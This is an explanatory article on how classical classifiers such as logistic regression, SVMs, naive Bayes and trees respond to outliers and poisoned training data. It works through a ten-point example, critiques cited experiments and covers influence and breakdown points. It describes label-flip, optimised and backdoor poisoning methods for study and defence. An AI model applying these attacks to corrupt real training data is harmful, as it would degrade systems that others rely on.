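# How classical classifiers respond to poisoned and outlying training data

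## Outliers, poisoned data and the classifiers in question

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or skin lesions into cancerous and benign. In supervised learning, a training algorithm builds the classifier from labelled examples, called training points. Each training point has features (measured properties such as word counts or pixel values) and a label, which records its class. Classical classifiers are those that do not use deep neural networks. They include logistic regression, support vector machines, naive Bayes, nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and ensembles of trees.

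In their standard forms, these methods treat every label and feature value as correct, but real data contain errors. Empirical studies put the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets at roughly 5%, according to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), and even the widely used test collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs) contain some. *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, a survey by Frénay and Verleysen (2014), gives the same figure for encoding errors in databases, across all fields, where nobody takes specific measures against them.

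In data poisoning, someone deliberately corrupts training data to change the trained model. The contamination rate, written ε, is the share of training points that are corrupted, whether deliberately or by accident.

### Ten points and two ways to spoil them

A dataset small enough to work through by hand makes the classifiers easier to compare. It has one feature and two classes, with class A at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and class B at 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. Suppose the true rule puts everything below 6 in A and everything above 6 in B. A good classifier then has its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, at or near 6.

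This dataset is corrupted with one bad point at a time, either a far outlier or a flipped point. The far outlier is an eleventh point at 31, labelled A. The flipped point is the existing point at 9, with only its label changed, from B to A.

| Version | Class A | Class B | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 0 |
| With the far outlier | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 31 | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 1/11, about 9% |
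| With the flipped point | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 7, 8, 10, 11 | 1/10, or 10% |

The far outlier lies 20 units beyond the nearest genuine point. The flipped point has a typical feature value of 9, the mean of class B.

### Three kinds of bad point

A training point can be odd in its features, in its label, or in both. Under the rule that everything above 6 is B, a point at 31 with the label B would have an extreme feature and a correct label. The flipped point has an ordinary feature and a wrong label. The far outlier has an extreme feature and a wrong label.

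Statisticians make the same distinctions in regression, where the outcome is a number and the model is a fitted line. A point with extreme features has leverage because it can pull hard on the line. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) separates "good" leverage points, which agree with the line through the other data and make the fit more accurate, from "bad" ones, which lie far from that line. A point with ordinary features and an outcome far from the line is a vertical outlier. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) applies the terms to classification, where the bad leverage points are generally the misclassified ones. In these terms, a point at 31 labelled B is a good leverage point, and the far outlier is a bad one.

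Papers on poisoning use "outlier" for all of these. *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) treats poisoning samples in general as outliers, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes robust statistics as a field concerned with outliers that an adversary may have placed. Smith and Martinez noted that there is no agreed definition of an outlier and no agreed way to tell noise from an exception.

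The looseness matters because wrong labels and strange features don't always occur together. As Frénay and Verleysen point out, a labelling error in a region where all classes are equally likely produces a point that looks like its neighbours. Conversely, a correctly labelled point may look strange because of a faulty measurement or because it records a rare event. They also cite studies in which label errors did more harm than feature errors, which they explain by the fact that a point has many features, of unequal importance, but only one label. Their example of a feature error is a small random disturbance in each measurement, though, so we can infer little from it about a value as extreme as 31.

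An outlier can be defined as a training point that fits its labelled class badly, because its features are extreme, its label is wrong, or both. In *Robust discriminant analysis*, Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024) measure how far a point lies from the centre of its labelled class, in units of that class's spread, and flag it if it lies farther out than 99% of normally distributed points would. With one feature, this cutoff is about 2.6 standard deviations. They estimate the centre and spread by methods that a few bad points cannot distort much, but in the example both can be calculated from the clean points. Class A has mean 3 and standard deviation 1.6, so the flipped point at 9 lies 3.8 standard deviations from the centre of A, and the far outlier lies 17.7 from it. Both exceed the cutoff, so they count as outliers of class A. Under its original label, the flipped point's distance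 would be zero.

Hubert and colleagues then ask how close a suspicious point lies to the class that the classifier prefers for it. A point close to that class probably has the wrong label. A point far from both classes more likely has strange features. The flipped point sits at the centre of B, while the far outlier is 13.9 standard deviations from that centre.

Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, flip the labels of the points farthest from the decision boundary and call those points outliers. This usage can mislead, because the points may be perfectly typical before the flip. In the ten-point example the farthest points are 1 and 11, and 11 lies only 1.3 standard deviations from the centre of B. The flip would make it an outlier, since it would then lie 5.1 standard deviations from the centre of its new class, A. *Label Sanitization against Label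 Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes the order correctly. An attacker flips points far from the boundary, and many of these then lie far from genuine points with the same label, so one can treat them as outliers.

### Accident, attack and the choice of points

Frénay and Verleysen list four causes of accidental label errors: labellers have too little information, experts or cheaper non-experts make mistakes, experts disagree on subjective tasks, and labels are recorded wrongly, as when someone accidentally clicks a spam button. These errors may affect all points with equal probability, or affect one class more than another, as when healthy patients in a medical study get a less reliable test because a biopsy would be too invasive. They may also depend on the features and cluster near the boundary, where the classes resemble each other. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive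 Introduction to Label Noise*, reported that the literature had not settled which pattern is the most realistic. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that model ordinary error by flipping labels uniformly at random.

Poisoning, by contrast, is deliberate. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022) defines it as an attack that manipulates training data to compromise the model's performance at test time. According to the attack classification of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), the attacker can insert new training points or modify existing ones. The far outlier is an insertion and leaves all ten genuine points in place. The flipped point is a modification. A label flip changes a point's class label but not its features, so here class A gains a false member and class B loses a true one.

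Attackers do not always control the labels. NIST describes an early attack on spam filters in which the poisoned training emails were labelled as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then blocked more legitimate messages. Checking each label by hand would have done little to prevent this.

How the attacker picks the points matters as well. For support vector machines, *Curie* (2016) lists flipping labels at random, flipping those near the support vectors (the points that define the boundary), flipping those farthest from the support vectors, and searching for the combination of flips that does the most harm. Random flips require no knowledge of the model, but farthest-point flips require a model to identify the points farthest from the decision boundary or classified most confidently. An attacker without access to the real model can train a surrogate on the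 same or similar data and use it to choose the points.

Optimised poisoning goes further and computes the most damaging points. In its usual form it is two nested problems:

$$
\max_{P}\; L\big(V,\hat\theta(P)\big), \qquad \hat\theta(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D\cup P,\theta).
$$

Here *D* is the clean training data, *P* the set of poisoned points, *V* a separate set of clean points, θ the model's parameters and *L* the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits. The inner problem is ordinary training on the contaminated data. The outer problem is to position the poisoned points so that the trained model does as badly as possible on *V*. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that early attacks on support vector machines worked this way and required full knowledge of the algorithm and its training data.

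If nothing limits the feature values, most optimised poisoned points will probably be outliers. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) explains that, with linear classifiers, an attacker can make the loss on a poisoned point arbitrarily large by pushing its features outward. Most studies do limit the fraction of training points an attacker can poison, typically to less than 30% according to Ramirez and colleagues. Two attacks that poison the same fraction, ε, may still have little in common, since one may flip labels at random and the other may use carefully computed points.

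### General and targeted damage

Some attackers poison training data to make a classifier worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning and distinguishes it from targeted poisoning, which changes the prediction for a few selected inputs, and from backdoor poisoning, which makes the model misclassify any input that contains a chosen pattern.

A backdoor can leave a classifier's overall accuracy almost unchanged. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, stamped a white square of 3 × 3 pixels on 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, relabelled those images as class 0, and trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest on the result. When they stamped the same square on test images from other classes, the models assigned between 96.7% and 100% of them to class 0. On unstamped images,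 accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points for MNIST digits and fell by at most 3.3 points for a harder set of clothing images.

The subject here is the general loss of accuracy on ordinary, clean inputs. A classifier that loses little accuracy on these inputs may still have a backdoor.

### From training data to prediction

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) describes training as choosing the weights that minimise the negative log-likelihood, to which each training point contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its recorded label. The decision boundary lies where *z* is zero and both classes have probability one half.

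A linear support vector machine also has a straight boundary, but it is trained to find the one with the widest margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest correctly classified training points. These points, called support vectors, determine the boundary's position. A "soft" margin allows some points to fall inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary, with a penalty that the user sets. A function called a kernel allows curved boundaries. Paracha's doctoral thesis, *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (2025), describes this method and the next four in more detail.

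Gaussian naive Bayes fits a bell curve to each feature within each class, using the mean and variance of that class's training points. For each class, it multiplies the heights of the curves at a new input's feature values by the share of training points in that class, then predicts the class with the largest product. It is called "naive" because it assumes that features vary independently within a class.

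The *k*-nearest-neighbours method stores the training data without fitting a model in advance. To classify a new input, it measures the distance from that input to every stored point and takes a majority vote among the *k* closest, where *k* is chosen by the user.

A decision tree applies a sequence of threshold tests, such as whether a feature is at most 6. At each step, training selects the test that produces the purest groups, often measured by Gini impurity. This is one minus the sum of the squared class shares, and it equals zero when a group holds one class. The ten clean points start with an impurity of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, and a single split at 6 reduces it to zero in both groups.

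A random forest trains many such trees. Each one gets its own random sample of the training points, drawn with replacement, and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The forest predicts the class that most trees choose.

Boosting also combines many trees, usually small ones, but builds them in sequence, so that each new tree is fitted with more emphasis on the errors of the earlier ones. AdaBoost, a well-known version, does this by raising the weight of misclassified training points before fitting the next tree. Its final prediction is a weighted vote of the trees.

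On the ten clean points, all seven methods put the boundary at or near 6. The support vector machine and the tree both put it midway between 5 and 7. Logistic regression and naive Bayes put it at 6 because the two classes mirror each other, and the nearest-neighbour vote also changes there. Boosting makes its first split at 6 and then has no errors to correct. A forest's boundary may be slightly to one side because its trees train on different samples.

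The two bad points pose different problems. The far outlier has no other training point within 20 units, while the flipped point sits in the middle of class B, between genuine members of B. Which classifiers does each point damage?

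## Measuring how much accuracy a classifier loses

Accuracy loss is a classifier's accuracy on clean test data after training on clean data, minus its accuracy on the same test data after training on poisoned data. A classifier that falls from 95% to 85% has lost 10 percentage points.

To measure lost accuracy, an experimenter sets aside a clean test set, chooses the kind and rate of corruption, selects the points to corrupt, retrains the classifier, and repeats the process with different random draws. A mistake at any step can produce a measured loss that has little to do with the classifier.

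The study of farthest-point flips by Paracha and colleagues is a useful example because it covers six classifiers and raises questions about several of these steps. The classifiers were a support vector machine, a decision tree, a random forest, *k*-nearest neighbours, Gaussian naive Bayes and a small neural network. The three datasets were Iris (four measurements of flowers from three species), MNIST (70,000 digits) and ISIC (603 skin lesions in four classes). The attacker knows the data and the type of classifier but not its settings, so it trains a surrogate of the same type to find the farthest points. The researchers flipped the labels of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the points, trained on three quarters of the data and tested on the rest.

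### Setting aside a clean test set

If the test set contains flipped labels, even an undamaged classifier will appear to lose accuracy, and a damaged one can score higher. In the ten-point example with the flipped point at 9, a classifier with its boundary at 6 follows the true rule exactly but matches only nine of the ten labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier with *k* = 1 matches all ten, because each stored point is its own nearest neighbour, but it misclassifies new inputs between 8.5 and 9.5.

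The size of the false loss is easy to work out. With two classes, a true accuracy of *a*, and random flips in a share ε of the test set, the measured accuracy is

$$
a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\,\varepsilon .
$$

A classifier with a true accuracy of 95% would score 81.5% if 15% of the test labels were wrong. With farthest-point flips it would score about 80%, because it would have classified nearly all of the flipped points correctly.

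Paracha and colleagues probably measured accuracy on a clean test set and wrote imprecise pseudocode. Their text describes the test set as clean, and a diagram in Paracha's thesis shows a clean test set in use and a poisoned one discarded. In the pseudocode, however, they flip the labels before splitting the data, which would put flipped labels in the test set. Those wrong test labels alone could produce roughly the losses they report on Iris with 15% flips, which were 12.28% for the decision tree and 17.52% for the forest.

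Splitting the data after flipping labels also makes the training set's contamination rate, ε, uncertain. In a dataset of 150 flowers, 15% is 22 flips. A random split would put 16 or 17 of them in the training set on average, but chance could easily move the training set's rate to 13% or 16%. An experimenter who splits first can set ε exactly.

### Fixing the corruption and its rate

The experimenter must also specify what happens to each corrupted point. With more than two classes, a flip needs a rule for choosing the new label. Khan and Abusaqer chose one of the incorrect labels at random. If they had drawn from all the labels, some points would have kept the correct one. With two classes, randomly relabelling 20% of the points changes only about 10% of all the labels, so the classifier will seem more robust than it is.

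How experimenters choose the poisoned points depends on what they want to measure. Random label flips simulate careless labelling, farthest-point flips simulate an attacker with a surrogate model, and optimised points estimate the worst case. A classifier that loses little accuracy under random flips may still lose a lot under optimised points. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) gave their attacker full knowledge of the training data, the model and any defence, which they consider unrealistic in most cases but necessary for finding the worst case.

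### What "farthest" means for each classifier

Paracha and colleagues calculated every training point's distance from the decision boundary, defining that distance differently for each type of classifier. The ten-point example shows how much the definitions differ.

| Classifier | Score used as distance | Highest scores among the ten clean points |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Decision value | 1 and 11, ignoring the sign |
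| Decision tree | Depth at which the point leaves the tree | All ten tie |
| Random forest | The same depth, averaged over the trees | All ten tie |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the farthest of the *k* neighbours | 1 and 11 if *k* = 5; 1, 5, 7 and 11 if *k* = 2 |
| Naive Bayes | Predicted class probability | 1 and 11, barely ahead of their neighbours |

A support vector machine predicts a point's class from the sign of its decision value. For a linear boundary, this value is proportional to the point's ordinary distance from the boundary. Paracha and colleagues used a cubic kernel, which produces a curved boundary, so the decision value need not be proportional to distance. With three or more classes, the machine produces several decision values per point, and the pseudocode doesn't specify how to combine them.

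For the tree, the measure of distance from the class boundary was the number of threshold tests a point passes through. This is a poor measure and may even rank points in reverse. A tree can classify points in a well-separated region after one or two tests but needs more where the classes overlap, so the deepest points tend to lie near a boundary. In Iris, a single test on petal size separates one species from the other two. An attack that starts with the deepest points would flip that species' labels last, although its flowers are the farthest from the other species.

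The nearest-neighbour score measures isolation, so a lone point in the gap between two classes would score highly even if it lay exactly on the boundary. In the example with *k* = 2, the two points closest to the boundary, 5 and 7, get the same score as the two extreme points. The naive Bayes score measures confidence, which soon levels off near 100%. The points at 1, 2 and 3 all get probabilities above 99.9%, so their order depends on tiny differences.

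The classifiers in the study trained on different flips even when ε was the same. If the tree lost less accuracy than the nearest-neighbour method, it may be more robust, or its flips may have been less harmful. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by training every classifier on every set of flips.

### Retraining, scaling and tuning

The poisoned run must repeat the final fit and all the preparation that depends on the training data, including scaling, which is easy to overlook. A common method rescales each feature so that its smallest training value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. On the clean ten points, inputs from 1 to 11 fill that whole range. Adding the far outlier at 31 squeezes them into the lowest third. This doesn't affect a decision tree, which uses only the order of the values, but in a nearest-neighbour method with several features, the squeezed feature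 would count for much less in the distances. An experimenter who reuses the scaling from the clean run will miss that damage.

Tuning can reduce how much accuracy a classifier loses to poisoning. Many classifiers have a regularisation strength, written λ, which sets how heavily training penalises large weights. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked logistic regression and deep neural networks with optimised poisoned points, and found that earlier studies had exaggerated the damage by holding λ fixed. A low λ left the model vulnerable to the attack, while a high one reduced its accuracy when there was no attack. When they chose λ again using a small trusted dataset, its value rose with the number of poisoned points, which reduced the attack's effect.

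A well-informed attacker can allow for this retuning. If the attacker and the user both work with the same clean validation set *V*, the problem becomes

$$
\min_{\lambda}\max_{P}\; L\big(V,\hat\theta(P,\lambda)\big), \qquad \hat\theta(P,\lambda)=\arg\min_{\theta} L(D\cup P,\theta,\lambda).
$$

The user chooses λ to make the loss on *V* small, and the attacker chooses the poisoned points *P* to make it large. As before, *D* is the clean training data and θ the model's parameters.

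For a fair comparison, the clean and poisoned runs should use the same tuning procedure, and neither should tune on the test set. The experimenter should also report whether the tuning data were clean. Someone without trusted data will have to tune on contaminated labels, and the setting that scores best on them may be one that reproduces the flipped labels.

Even a routine setting, such as the number of trees in a forest, can limit how widely a result applies. Paracha and colleagues used a surrogate forest of only three trees, while Khan and Abusaqer used a forest of 100. Three trees average out much less error than 100, so an accuracy loss measured on one forest may not apply to the other.

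### The sampling error of an accuracy loss

A test set can miss damage to a classifier. Suppose poisoning moves the boundary in the ten-point example from 6 to 6.9. The classifier still gets all ten original points right, so the measured loss is zero, but it will misclassify 9% of new inputs if they are spread evenly between 1 and 11.

More generally, the accuracy measured on *n* randomly drawn test points has a standard error, or typical chance deviation, of

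$$
\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} .
$$

At an accuracy of 95%, this gives the following values:

| Test points | Effect of one error, in points | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 57 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 17,500 | 0.006 | 0.2 |

The percentages reported by Paracha and colleagues show that their Iris test sets were small. The nearest-neighbour loss of 22.81% is 13 errors out of 57, and the tree's loss of 12.28% is 7 out of 57. Other Iris accuracies, such as 94.73%, 89.47% and 81.57%, fit 36, 34 and 31 correct answers out of 38. The usual Iris dataset has 150 flowers, and a quarter of that is about 38. Paracha and colleagues list 170, and a third of that is about 57. A quarter of 170 would be about 43, which fits neither group of figures. The results therefore seem to come from at least two different splits.

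A loss compares two classifiers on the same test points, so its standard error depends on how many answers change. Let *b* be the number of points that only the clean classifier gets right, and *c* the number that only the poisoned one gets right. Then

$$
\text{loss}=\frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad
\text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .
$$

On Iris, the nearest-neighbour classifier loses 22.8 points of accuracy, with a standard error of 5.6, and the tree loses 12.3, with a standard error of 4.3. These standard errors are the smallest possible, because they assume that no wrong prediction became correct after poisoning. Both losses are probably real. They differ by six flowers, or 10.5 points, with a standard error of about 7 if the two estimates are independent. This is weak evidence that one method withstands the attack better than the other.

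ISIC has a similar problem. Most of its figures in the study's table of neighbour counts are consistent with a test set of 151 lesions, so reducing the loss from 3.97 points to 3.31 means classifying one more lesion correctly. For MNIST, a test set of a quarter of the data would contain 17,500 digits, so the decision tree's loss of 15.18 points with 25% of the training labels flipped is far too large to be due to chance in which digits were tested.

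### Repeating the experiment

Even with a large test set, the measured loss depends partly on chance in which labels are flipped and how the model trains. Khan and Abusaqer tested on 2,000 clean images but used a single random seed, the number that determines every random draw. On clothing images, their random forest lost 0.70 percentage points of accuracy with 5% of the labels flipped and 0.20 points with 20% flipped. Chance is a likelier explanation for this ten-image difference than a benefit from more wrong labels. On digits, logistic regression lost 7.05 points (141 images) with 20% flipped, well beyond the sampling error of about one point.

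Paracha and colleagues report no seeds or repeated runs. They give a "variance" for each model, but it measures how far a single model's outputs deviate from their own average. For five of the six clean MNIST models it is between 8.24 and 8.36, and the digits 0 to 9 in equal numbers have a variance of 8.25. This variance therefore seems to reflect mostly the mix of digits the model predicts, and it cannot be used as an error bar for the accuracy loss.

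A better design would repeat the split, the label flips and the training with perhaps 20 seeds, use the same splits for every classifier, and report the mean accuracy loss with its standard deviation. Repeats on one fixed test set still show how much the loss depends on the flips, but they don't reduce that test set's sampling error.

### Reporting counts and errors by class

Error counts are easier to check than percentages alone. In their abstract, Paracha and colleagues report that naive Bayes's accuracy on Iris decreases by 56.07% with 15% of labels flipped. In the text, they report a fall from 92.98% to 56.14% as the flips increase to 25%, a loss of 36.84 points. They may have mistakenly given the remaining accuracy as the loss in the abstract, or naive Bayes may have done worse at 15% than at 25%. A 56-point loss would leave its accuracy near 37%, close to guessing among three species,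 and they do describe the model as failing at 15%.

Later versions do not resolve this. Paracha and colleagues repeat the 56.07% in the abstract of the journal article, published in February 2025, and Paracha's thesis repeats the figures from the text and the 170 flowers. The thesis also reports twelve nearest-neighbour accuracies for MNIST that match, to two decimal places, those for CTU-13, a dataset of network traffic. Such different data are unlikely to produce the same results by coincidence, so one set is probably a copying error.

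Overall accuracy also doesn't show which classes a model misclassifies. In another experiment, Paracha flipped 10% of the skin-lesion labels and tested models that had received extra training on slightly altered inputs. The test set had 115 benign lesions, 24 malignant ones and 12 in two indeterminate classes. Before poisoning, the support vector machine misclassified all 24 malignant lesions. Its error counts still give an accuracy of 78%, because most of the lesions were benign. A classifier that always answered "benign" would reach 76%.

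Poisoning raised the random forest's errors on benign lesions from 5 to 63 but reduced its errors on malignant lesions from 20 to 13. The forest became much less accurate overall but recognised more of the cancers, so a hospital would need to know both error counts.

The same counts point to a likely mistake in the headline result. Paracha lists 55 errors for the poisoned support vector machine, including 25 among the malignant lesions, which is impossible because there were only 24. These 55 errors give an error rate of 36%, but a neighbouring table lists 36% as the accuracy. If the two were swapped, the accuracy loss was about 15 points, far below the 38.5 points implied by the table.

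When classes are balanced, breaking results down by class is less likely to change the conclusions drawn from accuracy. Khan and Abusaqer also calculated macro-F1, which scores each class on both missed members and false alarms, then averages the scores. In their label-flipping experiments, the drop in macro-F1 was always within 0.2 points of the drop in accuracy.

### Probability quality

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so poisoning can distort the probabilities without lowering accuracy. For example, if random flips affect 10% of the training labels in two well-separated classes, a flexible model with plenty of data may keep its boundary in the right place but give the correct class a probability of 90% instead of nearly 100%.

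The log loss, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, would reflect this change by rising from nearly zero to about 0.105. This matters to anyone who acts on the probabilities. For example, a clinic that sends every case below 95% certainty to a doctor would refer almost no cases with the clean model but all of them with the poisoned one.

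## Linear boundaries in logistic regression and support vector machines

Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both predict a class from the sign of a score, *z* = *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w* holds the weights (or slopes), *x* the features and *b* the constant. The weights and constant determine the whole boundary, which is straight and cannot bend around one odd training point. Any adjustment that reduces the loss on that point therefore also changes the scores of other inputs. The ten-point example has a single slope, and its boundary lies at −*b*/*w*.

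### Losses that grow with distance

Let *y* be −1 for class A and +1 for class B. The product *m* = *yz* is then positive when the classifier gets a training point right and negative when it gets it wrong. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss and the support vector machine uses the hinge loss:

$$
\ell_{\text{logistic}}=\ln(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \nabla_w\,\ell_{\text{logistic}}=-\frac{y\,x}{1+e^{m}},
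$$

$$
\ell_{\text{hinge}}=\max(0,\,1-m), \qquad \nabla_w\,\ell_{\text{hinge}}=\begin{cases}-y\,x & \text{if } m<1\\ 0 & \text{if } m>1.\end{cases}
$$

The gradient, ∇, gives the change in the weights that increases the loss fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction until the gradients from all the points and from any penalty on large weights sum to zero.

Suppose the boundary is at 6 with a slope of 1, and a point is labelled A. If the point is at 9, its logistic loss is 3.05 and its hinge loss is 4. At 31 the losses are 25 and 26, and at 1,000 they are 994 and 995. A count of errors would add 1 in each case. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, trace the support vector machine's sensitivity to outliers to the fact that the hinge loss is unbounded. The hinge and logistic losses are both convex, meaning that their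 curves never bend downward, and a convex loss that falls as *m* rises must grow without limit as *m* falls.

The size of a point's gradient measures how strongly it affects the fit. Far on the wrong side of the boundary, *e*^*m* is almost zero, so both gradients are close to −*yx* and grow in proportion to the feature value. Far on the correct side, the logistic gradient shrinks exponentially and the hinge gradient is exactly zero. A point at 31 with the correct label, B, would therefore have almost no effect on either model. A wrong label on an ordinary point has a limited effect because, as *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* points out, the label can take only two values. A point's effect can grow without limit only if it has both a wrong label and an extreme feature value.

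### The ten-point example under three linear models

The simplest linear model to work through by hand fits one bell curve to each class and gives both curves the same variance. Its boundary has a formula:

$$
t=\frac{\mu_A+\mu_B}{2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_B-\mu_A}\,\ln\frac{n_A}{n_B},
$$

where μ is a class mean, σ² the shared variance (the average squared distance of the points from their own class mean) and *n* the number of points in a class. On the clean data the means are 3 and 9, the classes are equal in size, and *t* = 6.

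The far outlier raises the mean of A to 7.67 and the variance from 2 to 61.2. The midpoint between the means moves only to 8.33, which by itself would misclassify just the points at 7 and 8. But A has six points and B has five, and the second term multiplies this slight imbalance by the inflated variance. That adds 8.37 and puts the boundary at about 16.7. All of B then lies on A's side, so the model classifies only 5 of the 10 clean points correctly. With the flipped point, the mean of A is 4 and the variance is 5. The boundary moves to about 6.9, and all ten clean points are still classified correctly.

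A linear support vector machine minimises

$$
\tfrac12 w^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\,1-y_i z_i),
$$

where *C* sets the size of the soft-margin penalty. Take *C* = 1. The clean solution has a slope of 1 and a boundary at 6, with no hinge loss and a total of 0.5. If the far outlier arrives and the boundary stays put, the outlier adds 26, for a total of 26.5. The alternative is to set the slope to zero and *b* to −1, which calls every input A. The outlier then costs nothing and the five points of B cost 2 each, for a total of 10. No other line does better, so the machine abandons the feature entirely and gets 5 of 10 right.

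This collapse is abrupt. With the outlier at 30, the best line has a slope of 2/9 and a boundary at 6.5, and it classifies all ten clean points correctly. With the outlier at 31 or beyond, the best slope is exactly zero for any value of *C*. The flipped point does much less harm. It moves the boundary to 6.5 and lowers the slope to 2/3, but causes no errors on the clean points.

The clean classes separate perfectly, so a steeper slope always fits better, and logistic regression has no finite solution without a penalty on the slope. With the boundary at 6, the total loss falls from about 1.03 at a slope of 1 to 0.00009 at a slope of 10, and it keeps falling towards zero. Adding the penalty ½*w*², with the loss again weighted by *C* = 1, gives a slope of 1.15. Solving numerically with the far outlier included gives a slope of 0.021 and a boundary near 16.8. The flipped point instead reduces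 the slope to 0.67 and moves the boundary to about 7.3, so the model misclassifies the clean point at 7.

| Model | Boundary with the far outlier | Clean points right | Boundary with the flipped point | Clean points right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bell curves, shared variance | 16.7 | 5 of 10 | 6.9 | 10 of 10 |
| Support vector machine, *C* = 1 | None; everything is A | 5 of 10 | 6.5 | 10 of 10 |
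| Logistic regression, *C* = 1 | 16.8 | 5 of 10 | 7.3 | 9 of 10 |

The far outlier lowers each model's accuracy by 50 percentage points, compared with at most 10 for the flipped point. The bell curves and logistic regression still misclassify the outlier, since 31 remains on B's side of their boundaries. They reduce its loss by making the slope so shallow that the penalty for misclassifying it is small.

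### The influence of a single point

Retraining shows exactly how much one point matters, but with thousands of points it is slow. Statisticians use an approximation called influence, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought into wider use in machine learning. It measures how fast the fitted parameters change as a training point gains a little extra weight, η:

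$$
\left.\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\eta}\right|_{\eta=0}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(p,\hat\theta), \qquad H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_\theta^2 L(p_i,\hat\theta).
$$

Here θ̂ is the fitted parameters (the weights and the constant), *p* is the point in question, *L* is its loss including any penalty, and *n* is the number of training points. The gradient ∇*L* is the point's pull on the parameters. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from θ̂.

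The formula follows from the fact that the gradients of the training points sum to zero at the fitted parameters. Giving one point extra weight η adds η∇*L* to this sum. The parameters then shift by Δ until the change in gradient due to the curvature of the loss, *H*Δ, cancels the addition, so *H*Δ = −η∇*L*. Adding a point with full weight corresponds to η = 1/*n*.

For logistic regression, a training point's contribution to *H* is *q*(1 − *q*)*xx*ᵀ, where *q* is its predicted probability and *xx*ᵀ is the matrix of products of its features. Points near the boundary, with *q* near one half, therefore contribute the most for their size. Koh and Liang conclude that points with a high training loss have more influence, so outliers can dominate the parameters. They also conclude that a point has more influence if it pulls the parameters in a direction in which the other data vary little, because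 moving the parameters that way hardly affects the other points.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" describes an experiment with hospital records. Removing 20 of the 24 children from a training set of about 20,000 diabetic patients left four, three of whom had been readmitted. Logistic regression then mispredicted readmission for many children in the test set. For one such child, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The weight on the "child" feature did not look unusual, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights.

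The approximation works only for small changes. In the ten-point example, if the feature is measured from 6, the far outlier lies at 25. At the clean logistic fit, the outlier's gradient with respect to the slope is 25, and the curvature, summed over the ten points and the penalty, is 3.05. The formula therefore predicts that the slope will fall by 8.2, from 1.15 to about −7, but retraining gives a slope of 0.021. The prediction is too large because a single step calculated from the clean fit doesn't account for how the gradients change as the slope falls. The outlier's gradient shrinks, while the opposing gradient from the genuine points grows.

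The estimate is much better with a large dataset, where each point has a small share of the total weight. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression on 55,000 digits, then retrained it after removing each of the 500 most influential points in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a linear support vector machine, the raw formula overestimated the changes considerably, because the hinge loss has no curvature on either side of its kink and the formula does not account for how close a support vector lies to the kink. Replacing the kink with a narrow curve raised the correlation between predicted and actual changes to 0.95.

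### Logistic slopes that shrink to zero

A model's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad training points that can make the fitted model useless. In *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved that added outliers break logistic regression by driving its slopes to zero, which makes the model give every input the same probability. They also proved that added outliers can never drive the slopes to infinity, contrary to what was once commonly believed.

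Their theorem applies to logistic regression without a penalty, on clean data in which the classes overlap. With *k* features and *n* clean points, 2*k* well-placed outliers are enough to make the slopes as small as one likes, so the breakdown point is at most

$$
\frac{2k}{n+2k}.
$$

With 10 features and 1,000 clean points, this is 20 outliers, or about 2% of the enlarged dataset. The bound falls towards zero as the dataset grows.

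The proof compares every possible model with one whose slopes and constant are all zero. That model gives each point a probability of one half, for a total loss of (*n* + 2*k*) ln 2, and the fitted model must do at least as well. Choose any small δ. Along each feature's axis, at a great distance, place two points with identical features and opposite labels. Now consider a model whose slopes have a combined length above δ:

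- If its boundary passes far from one of these pairs, one member of the pair lies deep on the wrong side, and its loss alone exceeds the zero model's total.
- If the boundary passes close to every pair, it must lie far from the genuine data. All the genuine points are then on the same side, and a genuine point of the other class has a loss above that total.

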